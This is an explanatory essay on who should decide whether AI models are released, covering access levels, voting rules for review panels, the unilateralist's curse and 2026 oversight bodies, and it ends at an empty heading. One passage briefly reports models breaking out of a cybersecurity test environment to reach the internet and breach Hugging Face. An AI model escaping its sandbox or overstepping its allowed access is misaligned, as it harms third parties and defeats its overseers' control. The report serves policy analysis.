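# Centralized and distributed review of AI releases: who should decide which capabilities go out

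## What a release decision is and who takes it

A release decision is the choice of whether, when and to whom a developer makes an AI model available. Laboratories face the same choice over hazardous research results, such as a method for making a virus spread more easily. In both cases, somebody has to judge beforehand whether the model or result is safe enough to release, and release review is the process for making that judgement.

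Under central review, one body decides whether a release goes ahead. Today that is usually the company that built the model, often after outsiders have tested it, but it could be a government agency. Under distributed review, several bodies judge the same release separately, and their verdicts are combined by a stated rule, such as requiring approval from all of them or from a majority.

### The range of release

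Release is a matter of degree, though news reports tend to treat a model as either released or unreleased. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and described six levels of access. At the most closed level, only the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Hosted access lets people use a model through a website or app, as with ChatGPT. An API lets other people's software query the model, so researchers can study it systematically, and some developers also let customers adapt it. With a downloadable model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A fully open release adds everything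 else, including the training data and the code.

Staged release differs from the other items on this list because it is a way of moving between levels. Solaiman also treats gating, or vetting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can make at several of the levels. In practice, developers tend to give a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) first to their own staff, then to selected partners, and then to paying customers and the public, who use it on the developer's servers. Some developers also publish the weights.

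Internal use belongs in a discussion of release because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a flaw in the set-up of a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases. Similarly, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal deployment among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

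Another of the committee's ten gaps is weak safeguards for irreversible release, and the steps differ sharply in how reversible they are. A developer who serves a model through an API can monitor how people use it, limit how often they query it and block any of them at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). But switching off access does not undo harm that users have already done, and attackers can sometimes extract information about a model through its API. Once the weights are on other people's machines, the developer loses all of these controls. Users can run the model unobserved, retrain it for harmful purposes and disable its content filters, and nobody can recall the copies.

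Vetting the people who may download a model gives limited protection, because researchers share files and the developer cannot see them do it. Stability AI had a similar problem in 2022. It had planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, with hosted access first and the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Making the weights public is the one step that nobody can reverse, and a leak can cause it without anyone having decided on it.

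Even when a model's weights are open, not everyone can run it at first, because the hardware can be expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's large Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, costing $200,000 or more, but a small model derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model could run on a personal computer. Cost keeps some misusers out for a while, but it is weak protection because people can rent chips or make smaller versions of a model, and the developer controls neither.

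### Two ways to be wrong

A false approval occurs when something is released that should have been held back. For example, a company might publish the weights of a model that turns out to be able to walk an untrained person through making a nerve agent. A false refusal occurs when something is held back that should have been released. A developer might withhold a model that is very good at finding software flaws because it fears criminals would use it, even though hospitals and banks would have used the model to patch far more flaws than criminals could have exploited.

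Wrongly refusing a release and wrongly approving one rarely do equal harm. A reviewer can reverse a mistaken refusal after a month, with the loss of a month's benefits, but can't undo a mistaken release of open weights. Even so, if the refused model would have sped up the search for a drug, some patients will die before the refusal is reversed. Refusal also leaves a few rich companies in control of powerful systems and the influence that comes with them, which Solaiman counts among the main arguments for openness.

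A developer loses sales directly from a false refusal, while other people bear most of the harm from a false approval. This is probably the simplest argument for having someone other than the developer review the model. A government reviewer may lean toward refusal, because a disaster that follows an approval has visible victims and gets press coverage, while the harm from delaying a patch or a cure usually goes unnoticed.

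Suppose that a false approval would do nine times as much damage as a false refusal. Approving is then worthwhile only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below one in ten. If the developer can shut the model off at the first sign of trouble, a false approval might do only twice as much damage as a false refusal, and the reviewer can accept a chance of up to one in three. The same test results could therefore justify approving a model for hosted access but refusing the release of its weights.

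### Testing, setting the standard, deciding, and releasing without asking

Testing an AI model and deciding whether to release it are jobs for different people, though debates about AI oversight often conflate them. Testing a model means giving it tasks and reporting what it does. Pre-deployment testing is done by the developer or by outsiders before the model reaches users, and it need not involve a verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in 2024 that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

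Somebody also has to set the standard by deciding which results are bad enough to block a model's release. A chemistry test published in October 2026 shows how separate this job can be from testing. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. A score of 67% does not settle whether a model should be released until somebody has decided what score is too high. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the government has to make the policy decisions.

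Executive Order 14409, the US order of June 2026 on advanced AI, lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for one class of models and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody else in a position to catch a mistake.

The release decision comes after testing, and a developer may release a model even if a tester finds it alarming. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the public tester and the company reach different assessments. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

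Finally, rival developers and anyone who steals a set of weights could release a similar capability without asking anyone. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI assessed the model, but an American testing centre has no say over what a Chinese company publishes.

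### Two meanings of "distributed"

People use "distributed" for two arrangements with opposite effects on caution. In distributed review, several bodies review one release. If all of them must approve it, adding a reviewer can only make release less likely, because one more party might object. The other arrangement involves independent releasers, several actors who each hold the same capability and can release it without the others' consent. Adding another releaser can only make release more likely, because one willing actor is enough. This is true even when all of them are careful and mean well, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

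How much caution a panel adds depends on how many reviewers must approve a release. If one approval out of five is enough, the developer needs to convince only the most lenient reviewer, and the panel works much like five parties who can each decide to release independently.

People who dislike leaving so much power with one company or one government can ask for more outside reviewers or for more open weights, which is perhaps why the two are confused. More reviewers tend to slow releases down, while more open weights let more people release a modified version of the model, or build on it, without review.

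In 2026, American and British testers can both examine an OpenAI model before launch, but neither has any power over Z.ai. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On cybersecurity, a leading company that holds a model back may therefore gain only about half a year before someone else can release a comparable one. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that with many actors able to build powerful AI, much depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

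### Who holds these roles in December 2026

In most cases, developers decide whether to release a model and other organisations test it. CAISI, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI does similar work for the British government and advises companies on their safety decisions. The think tank CEPA says METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models could copy themselves without human help. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has more legal power. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act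 now lets it restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market.

Elsewhere the legal power to block a release is limited. Every major US developer takes part in CAISI's programme voluntarily, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) noted in May that the centre lacks permanent legal standing. UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile its access proved in September, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

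British politicians disagree about whether to change this. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for public release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). In October the government proposed a clause for a cybersecurity bill, which Smith (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026) interprets as giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, arguing that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it regulated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Any country with few frontier developers of its own has this problem, because it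 can refuse a model for its own market but the model may still be released everywhere else.

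## How the voting rule changes the mistakes

When several reviewers can block a release, the decision rule (how many of them must approve) usually matters more than the size of the panel.

### One approval or all of them

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising such decisions. In a polyarchy, any one unit can go ahead with a project, as in a market, where one firm may take up an idea that another has turned down. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. People in both sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. If they are equally good judges, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so neither is better in general.

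In the longer working paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) explain the choice using the case of two reviewers. Under either arrangement, a project goes ahead if both approve it and is rejected if both refuse it. The arrangements differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice depends on whether projects with one approval and one refusal are worth accepting on average.

Suppose that each of two reviewers passes a dangerous model 10% of the time and refuses a safe one 20% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. The reviewers will disagree about 32% of the safe models (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 18% of the dangerous ones (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 304 safe models and 9 dangerous ones. Releasing all of these rather than refusing them avoids 304 false refusals but adds 9 false approvals. This does less damage overall only if a false approval is less than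 about 34 times as damaging as a false refusal.

### Five reviewers and five rules

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to a panel of n reviewers that releases a project if at least k of them approve. If each reviewer independently approves with probability p, the panel's chance of approving is

P(at least k approvals) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

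where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. In the example, p is 0.1 for a dangerous model and 0.8 for a safe one.

Suppose five reviewers judge each model independently, and each wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 20% of safe ones. If any one approval is enough, the panel approves a dangerous model 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5) and refuses a safe one 0.03% of the time (0.2^5). If all five must approve, the panel approves a dangerous model only 0.001% of the time (0.1^5) but refuses a safe one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5).

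Under a three-of-five rule, the panel releases a model that gets three, four or five approvals. For a dangerous model, the chances of these outcomes are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.9%. The panel refuses a safe model if it gets zero, one or two approvals. Those chances are 0.00032, 0.0064 and 0.0512, which add up to 5.8%.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
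|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 20% |

Going from one reviewer to five can therefore quadruple the rate of false approvals or divide it by 10,000, depending on the rule. Of the rules compared here, only those that require two or three approvals make both kinds of mistake less often than a single reviewer does.

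### The jury theorem and its conditions

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the classic result about majorities, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions: every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties. In the example, a lone reviewer is right about a safe model 80% of the time, a majority of three 90%, a majority of five 94% and a majority of nine 98%.

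Nobody should expect near certainty in practice. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) points out that a completely reliable system built from unreliable parts needs an infinite number of them, and so has an infinite cost. Independence is also hard to achieve, because reviewers who rely on the same evidence tend to be misled together.

The condition on competence is easier to overlook. Suppose a model is dangerous in an unfamiliar way, and each reviewer has only a 40% chance of noticing. A majority of five will catch the danger 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) notes that a single decision maker does best when members are right less than half the time. That holds for majority voting, but a panel can do better under a stricter rule. If all five must approve, one refusal stops the release, and the panel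 catches the danger 92% of the time.

A reviewer can have a good overall record and still miss most dangerous models. If one model in twenty is dangerous, a reviewer who is right about 90% of the safe models and only 40% of the dangerous ones is still right 87.5% of the time. A more demanding version of the theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, therefore requires members to be right more than half the time in each situation separately. For release review, this means measuring how often a reviewer catches dangerous models, which is hard when there have been few of them.

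### Putting a price on each mistake

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. Let π be the share of models that are dangerous and c the cost of a false approval, with the cost of a false refusal set at 1. The expected loss per model is then

π × c × (chance of approving a dangerous model) + (1 − π) × (chance of refusing a safe one).

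Raising the requirement from k approvals to k + 1 changes the outcome only for models that get exactly k. It is worth doing if

c × π × P(exactly k approvals, if dangerous) > (1 − π) × P(exactly k approvals, if safe).

The reasoning for the split verdict also applies to a panel of five. If 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, about 3.6 dangerous models and 48.6 safe ones will get exactly two approvals. Requiring a third approval blocks all of these, so it is worth doing if a false approval is more than about 13 times as bad as a false refusal. By the same calculation, a fourth approval is worth requiring if a false approval is more than about 480 times as bad, and a fifth if it is more than about 17,300 times as bad.

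The next table gives the expected loss per 1,000 models for three cost ratios, in units of one false refusal.

| Approvals needed | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 205 | 2,048 | 20,476 |
| 2 of 5 | **47** | 414 | 4,079 |
| 3 of 5 | 59 | **98** | 483 |
| 4 of 5 | 250 | 252 | **273** |
| 5 of 5 | 639 | 639 | 639 |
| One reviewer alone | 240 | 690 | 5,190 |

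At a ratio of 10, the panel should require two approvals. If it requires all five, it does far worse than a single reviewer, even though it has five times the staff. At a ratio of 1,000, it should require four approvals. If it requires only one, it does about four times as much damage as a single reviewer.

Requiring all five approvals looks wasteful at all three ratios, but much higher ratios are possible. If a model's weights are released openly and the danger is a pandemic, a false approval could easily be more than 17,300 times as bad as withholding an ordinary model. Above a ratio of about 620,000, the panel should refuse everything, because even five approvals leave too much risk. Someone who believes the stakes are that high needs better tests or a safer form of release more than a stricter vote.

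The share of dangerous models matters as much as the cost ratio. If only one model in 200 is dangerous, a cost ratio of 1,000 calls for three approvals instead of four. People who agree about how bad a disaster would be may therefore favor different rules only because they disagree about how often models are dangerous.

Sah and Stiglitz showed that a panel should require more approvals when the mix of projects is worse. They also showed that a larger panel should require more approvals than a smaller one, but the number should rise by less than the number of added members. A simple majority is exactly right in the special case where reviewers are equally prone to both errors and where accepting every project unseen would break even on average.

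### One expert against a panel

The case for larger panels based on Condorcet's theorem assumes that the extra members are as good as the first. Suppose a reviewer who is right 95% of the time is joined by two colleagues who are each right 70% of the time. A majority of the three is right only 89% of the time, because the colleagues sometimes outvote the expert when the expert is right.

One remedy is to give better reviewers more weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) cites a proof that, under some assumptions, a weighted majority is the best rule for choosing between two options. If reviewers' errors are independent, the right weight is the logarithm of the odds that a reviewer is correct, which is about 2.9 for the expert here and 0.85 for each colleague. Four such colleagues, all agreeing, could overrule the expert, but three could not. With only two colleagues,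 the expert's vote would always decide the outcome.

It takes many weak reviewers to replace a strong one. Under majority rule, nine independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time do about as well as one who is right 90% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, it takes about forty to match that.

The same thing happens in the five-reviewer example. Suppose a government laboratory with classified knowledge of weapons passes only 1% of dangerous models and refuses only 5% of safe ones. At a cost ratio of 100, its expected loss is 98 per 1,000 models, the same as the five ordinary reviewers' loss under their best rule. If those five were instead generalists who are wrong 30% of the time about dangerous and safe models alike, their best rule would be to require four of five approvals, and their expected loss would be 602, about six times the laboratory's.

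Scarce expertise makes this trade-off harder, because a country that sets up five review bodies may have to split a few specialists among them. *More, better or different?* (2024) argues that the usual theorem is a poor guide to designing committees because it treats each member's competence as fixed. Members usually have some time to learn before they vote, so a fixed budget could pay for more reviewers or give fewer reviewers more time with the model.

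Data from breast cancer screening are more favourable to panels. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed 106,093 screening examinations in the Netherlands. A single radiologist would have caught 64% of the cancers on average, but the eight radiologists ranged from 52% to 75%, so detection depended on which one read the images. Two radiologists caught 69%, well short of the 87% expected if their errors were independent. One radiologist and two radiographers, the less specialised staff who take the images, would have caught 75% if every woman flagged by any of them had been referred.

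Clearing a woman only when nobody objects is like requiring every reviewer to approve a release, and both rules lead to more false alarms. Compared with a single radiologist, the mixed team would have raised referrals from 1.2% to 2.0% of the women screened, and the share of referred women who had cancer would have fallen from 37% to 28%. Duijm and colleagues concluded that such a team could substitute for a second radiologist where radiologists are scarce.

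Delay can also favour the single expert. Reviewers who work one after another use less staff time than a panel working in parallel, because one refusal ends the process. If all five must approve, the models in the example need an average of 3.2 reviews each instead of five. But every model that passes has to wait through five successive reviews, and Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value if competitors get there first. A parallel panel avoids most of this delay.

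If a false refusal keeps a safe model from its users for a year, each extra month of review adds one-twelfth of the loss from a false refusal for every safe model that eventually passes. Under the three-of-five rule, that is about 75 units per 1,000 models. At a cost ratio of 100, a month's delay raises the panel's loss from 98 to about 172. The expert laboratory is clearly better than the panel if it can avoid that month, though the panel still does much better than one ordinary reviewer, whose loss is 690.

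### Verdicts between yes and no

The model assumes that each reviewer votes yes or no and the panel counts the votes. According to *When Consensus Acquits*, the standard theory justifies a simple threshold when votes are honest and errors are independent, because the count then contains all the useful information in the votes (this fails if someone may have captured the panel). Real testers know more than a yes or no can convey. One may have found a slight biology risk and another a severe hacking risk, but each finding would count as one no vote.

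Reviewers can also treat disagreement as a reason to look again. In breast screening, one rule is to recall every woman whom either of two readers flags. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, over 99,013 screens, adding a second reader under this rule found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms. Many programmes instead discuss disputed cases before deciding whom to recall. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed 815 such cases from one unit. The discussions led to the recall of 312 women, 40 of whom had cancer, and spared the other 503 a recall.

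A panel that is split over an AI model could similarly ask for more tests, or approve hosted access while refusing to release the weights. Either option would make the trade-off less severe than in the tables, which cover only full release or no release.

### Reviewers who know that others will check

The calculations so far also assume that a reviewer votes the same way under every rule. Suppose that all five reviewers must approve, and one reviewer's tests suggest that a model is dangerous. That reviewer's vote matters only if the other four approve, and if they are competent, the model is in that case probably safe. In the example, the chance that it is dangerous is then about one in 17,300, so a reviewer who cares only about getting the right outcome may approve despite the tests.

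If everyone reasons like this, the panel loses the objections it was set up to collect. The political scientists Feddersen and Pesendorfer built a model of criminal juries in which honest voting is never stable under a unanimity rule, and requiring unanimity leads to both more convictions of the innocent and more acquittals of the guilty. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) argues in reply that the result changes once jurors can talk to each other and a split jury leads to a mistrial. Release reviewers could presumably talk too. Many people also simply want to vote for what they believe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and this may be especially true of a tester whose name is on a published report.

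There is evidence that people vote differently when the rule changes. In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke describe the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, which had been missing good investments because its partners demanded too much agreement. The firm changed its rule so that one partner's vote was enough, and the partners became much less willing to vote yes. They then ran experiments in which participants played partners in such a firm. Lowering the number of votes required made individuals less likely to support an investment, which partly cancelled the effect of the lower requirement.

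Sah and Stiglitz had predicted this. In their model, reviewers set lower standards when every project also has to pass another reviewer, and higher standards when their own approval is final. This can reverse which arrangement is better. With fixed standards, a worse mix of projects favoured the hierarchy. But when reviewers chose their own standards, in an example where good and bad projects had equal stakes, the polyarchy did better whenever most projects were bad.

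A lower bar sometimes helps. Suppose each reviewer becomes more lenient because all five must approve, and now passes 30% of dangerous models and refuses only 5% of safe ones. The share of dangerous models the panel approves rises from 0.001% to 0.24%, but the share of safe models it refuses falls from 67% to 23%. At a cost ratio of 1,000, its expected loss falls from 639 to 336, because the original rule was too strict.

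Reviewers who put in less effort get worse at telling dangerous models from safe ones. If five careless reviewers each made each kind of mistake 30% of the time, a three-of-five panel would approve 16% of dangerous models instead of 0.9%. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that members of large groups may feel less responsible and try less hard, but experiments on inspection work have had mixed results. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier researchers found less effort among people handling several tasks, but not among people whose partner was only moderately reliable, and that a poor partner sometimes made people try harder. If release reviewers behave similarly, the risk of careless review is greatest when a busy agency checks a model that a tester with an excellent reputation has already passed.

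## When any one of many can release

The panels described so far could count votes because nobody could release the model without them. Among independent releasers, one willing actor is enough.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why letting any one member of a group release something goes wrong even when everyone means well. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences or a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread through the field.

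### How the risk grows with the number of actors

In their model, every actor wants to release something if and only if the release would be good for the world. Nobody knows its true value V, so each actor forms an estimate, which is V plus a random error. If V is negative, an actor releases by mistake whenever the error is large enough to make the estimate positive. With N actors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

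1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x.

Suppose a release has a true value of −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical misjudgement. One actor would release it 16% of the time, at least one of five would release it 58% of the time, and at least one of ten 82%. If the harm were twice as large, a lone actor would release it only 2% of the time, but at least one of ten would still release it 21% of the time.

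The model already assumes that every actor has good motives and is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the value of release, so good motives don't prevent the problem. Release depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high even when every estimate is honest. With five actors, it is too high by 1.16 on average. Condorcet's theorem shows that majorities become more reliable as a group of competent judges grows, but the highest estimate becomes less reliable. A general tendency toward pessimism only slows this down, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas noted in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper. As long as a large enough error is possible, one actor will eventually make it as more are added.

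Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. If many bidders estimate what an item is worth and the highest bidder gets it, the winner has probably overestimated its value and paid too much. But the loss in an auction falls on the winner, while the harm from releasing a dangerous virus or model falls on everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues give some real cases too. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two in 1859 for hunting, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was undemocratic. Bostrom and colleagues think it may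 be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

### Setting a higher bar

Experienced bidders allow for the winner's curse by bidding less than the item seems to be worth. Independent releasers can similarly require a higher estimate before they release. If each of five actors requires an estimate above about 0.83, instead of above zero, the chance that at least one releases the harmful item falls from 58% back to 16%.

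Raising each actor's bar has surprisingly little downside. A release worth +1 still happens about 98% of the time, because each actor would approve it 57% of the time under the higher bar and only one has to. A single actor with a bar of zero would release it only 84% of the time. The bar has to rise with the number of actors, from about 0.39 for two to 1.12 for ten.

The correction works because an actor's choice changes the outcome only if nobody else releases. Each actor should therefore judge the release as if everyone else had reviewed it and declined. If the others are competent, their refusal is evidence that an actor who favors release has made a mistake. The same reasoning was a problem on a unanimous panel because it could lead a worried reviewer to approve, but here it leads an enthusiastic actor to hold back.

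Bostrom and colleagues find that the best bar is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four when good and bad releases are equally common and most have a value near zero. These bars are a little higher than the ones above because they are set to give the best average result over all releases, while those above only bring the error rate on one harmful release back to that of a single actor.

Some actors may have only a yes-or-no signal, so they can't require stronger evidence before releasing. The 2013 paper gives the example of a light that turns green when a release seems good and is right 75% of the time. If five actors all release on green, and good and bad releases are equally likely and matter equally, they will release 76% of the bad items. They would do better if each acted on a green light only about 43% of the time, chosen at random. They would then release 43% of the bad items and 86% of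 the good ones.

All of this relies on assumptions that may fail for AI developers:

- **They know how many others there are.** If everyone sets a bar for five actors and there are really fifty, the chance of the harmful release is 82%.
- **Their errors are independent.** If all five make the same error, they amount to one actor with too high a bar, and the release worth +1 happens only 57% of the time.
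- **Everyone applies the bar.** If one of the five ignores it, the chance of the harmful release rises from 16% to 27%.
- **They want the same thing.** An actor who gains from a release that hurts others has no reason to hold back.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation who are acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The paper describes three ways to do this, which differ considerably in what someone who disagrees with the group would have to do.

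The actors could share their evidence and reasoning. A dissenter who favors release has to explain why and listen to the case against, but nobody has to give way. People often still disagree after a full discussion, and they may not know who else holds the capability. Sometimes they also disagree about whether the information is safe to share. For example, a developer that shows its rivals how it got a model to design a pathogen has already released something dangerous.

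A dissenter could also revise their beliefs, treating their own confidence as a sign that they may, by bad luck, have the highest estimate. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. Real people don't meet these conditions, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that people usually can't do the necessary calculation.

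Under the last option, moral deference, dissenters keep their beliefs but do not act on them, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or let one member decide for everyone. A member who cannot contact the others could imagine how they would vote and follow that result. In 2019, a student who had built a copy of GPT-2 held it back after hearing other people's arguments, a decision similar to moral deference.

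The next table compares these options for five actors, using the same assumptions about errors as before.

| How the five actors decide | Release worth −1 happens | Release worth +1 happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| One of them decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Each demands an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 98% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

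Voting and pooling work best, but both require the actors to find each other, talk and keep their agreements. The most a developer can do alone is set a higher bar for release.

If only those able to release a capability can vote on it, the vote leaves out anyone who judged the capability too dangerous to build, so it will lean toward release. An AI company that stopped work on a hazardous model would lose its say over the models of companies that carried on. The vote also leaves out the millions of people the release would affect. On the other hand, Bostrom and colleagues suggest excluding any actor who intends to release whatever the result.

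### When any one actor can block

The argument also works in reverse. If any one of five actors can block a release worth +1, and each blocks it when its estimate is negative, at least one will block it 58% of the time. The most pessimistic actor decides for everyone, and the remedy is for each actor to block only if its estimate is below about −0.83. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution.

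Under the principle of conformity, a lone objector should give way just as a lone enthusiast should, so the principle is not a general argument for caution. It also counts against requiring unanimous approval, which blocked two-thirds of safe models in the five-reviewer example. Unlike a decision to block, though, a decision to release can't be reversed once the weights are published.

### Objections to the argument

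In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it to the next stage, because later trials exist to catch side effects. An economy needs entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless. Almost any country could afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air, but in practice governments settle such matters in long negotiations.

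Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, which includes rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. His examples include laboratory work that makes flu viruses more dangerous and future AI, which he puts in all three categories. On the release of powerful AI models, his response therefore supports the paper. Some protection has appeared since 2016, including government testing centres and the EU's AI Act, but no institution can stop developers worldwide from publishing weights.

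*The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good* (Hornbein, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, is a more hostile response. People already face strong pressure not to act alone, including loyalty to friends and the threat of lawsuits, lost funding and prison, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. Hornbein thinks a principle of conformity would slow progress further, and cites people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Hornbein also argues that in areas like weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a release should point to a specific harm.

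That last demand is reasonable, and a reviewer with test results can meet it. The examples are weaker evidence. Several commenters on Hornbein's post argued that new technology lets one person do irreversible harm on a global scale, which earlier dissenters could not do. Another replied that people in every age could have said this. Releasing open weights, at least, is clearly irreversible.

Bostrom and colleagues raised the historical objection themselves. They admit that the world might well be worse off if people had always followed the principle, because dissenters started much of what now counts as progress. In the 2013 version, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they offer several replies. People may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the rest. Humanity may have been lucky in its long bet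 on science. Or past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by counteracting that deference.

The 2013 paper notes that removing the curse alone could make things worse if people are still too deferential. But the other pressures on AI developers mostly favour release. A company gains customers, investment and prestige by releasing a model, and may lose them to a rival if it waits. The historical record is therefore a weaker objection for AI releases than for scientific theories or political dissent.

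Another of Hornbein's commenters pointed out that self-interest is also a problem, because the argument assumes that everyone is trying to estimate the same common good. Officials who kept quiet about the Vietnam War were not neutral judges of whether Daniel Ellsberg should leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret history that showed how badly the war was going. If the leading AI companies voted on whether a small rival could publish its weights, they would have a financial reason to say no. A majority vote among interested parties is weak evidence of what is good for the world. The 2013 paper also warns that the principle could make powerful groups better at acting together, and suggests that counting the votes of outsiders might have justified Ellsberg's leak.

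Conformity can silence a minority that is right, even when everyone has good motives. If four companies think a model is dangerous because they all trust the same flawed test, the fifth may be the only one with useful information. One of Hornbein's commenters suggests that people form their own views and argue for them but act on the combined judgement. This is fairly easy to do with AI. A developer who thinks the others are too cautious can publish its test results and withhold the weights, and if it is right, the result is a delay. Similarly, an employee who reveals that a model is dangerous is doing something very different from one who leaks the model.

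### How many developers, and how long a lead

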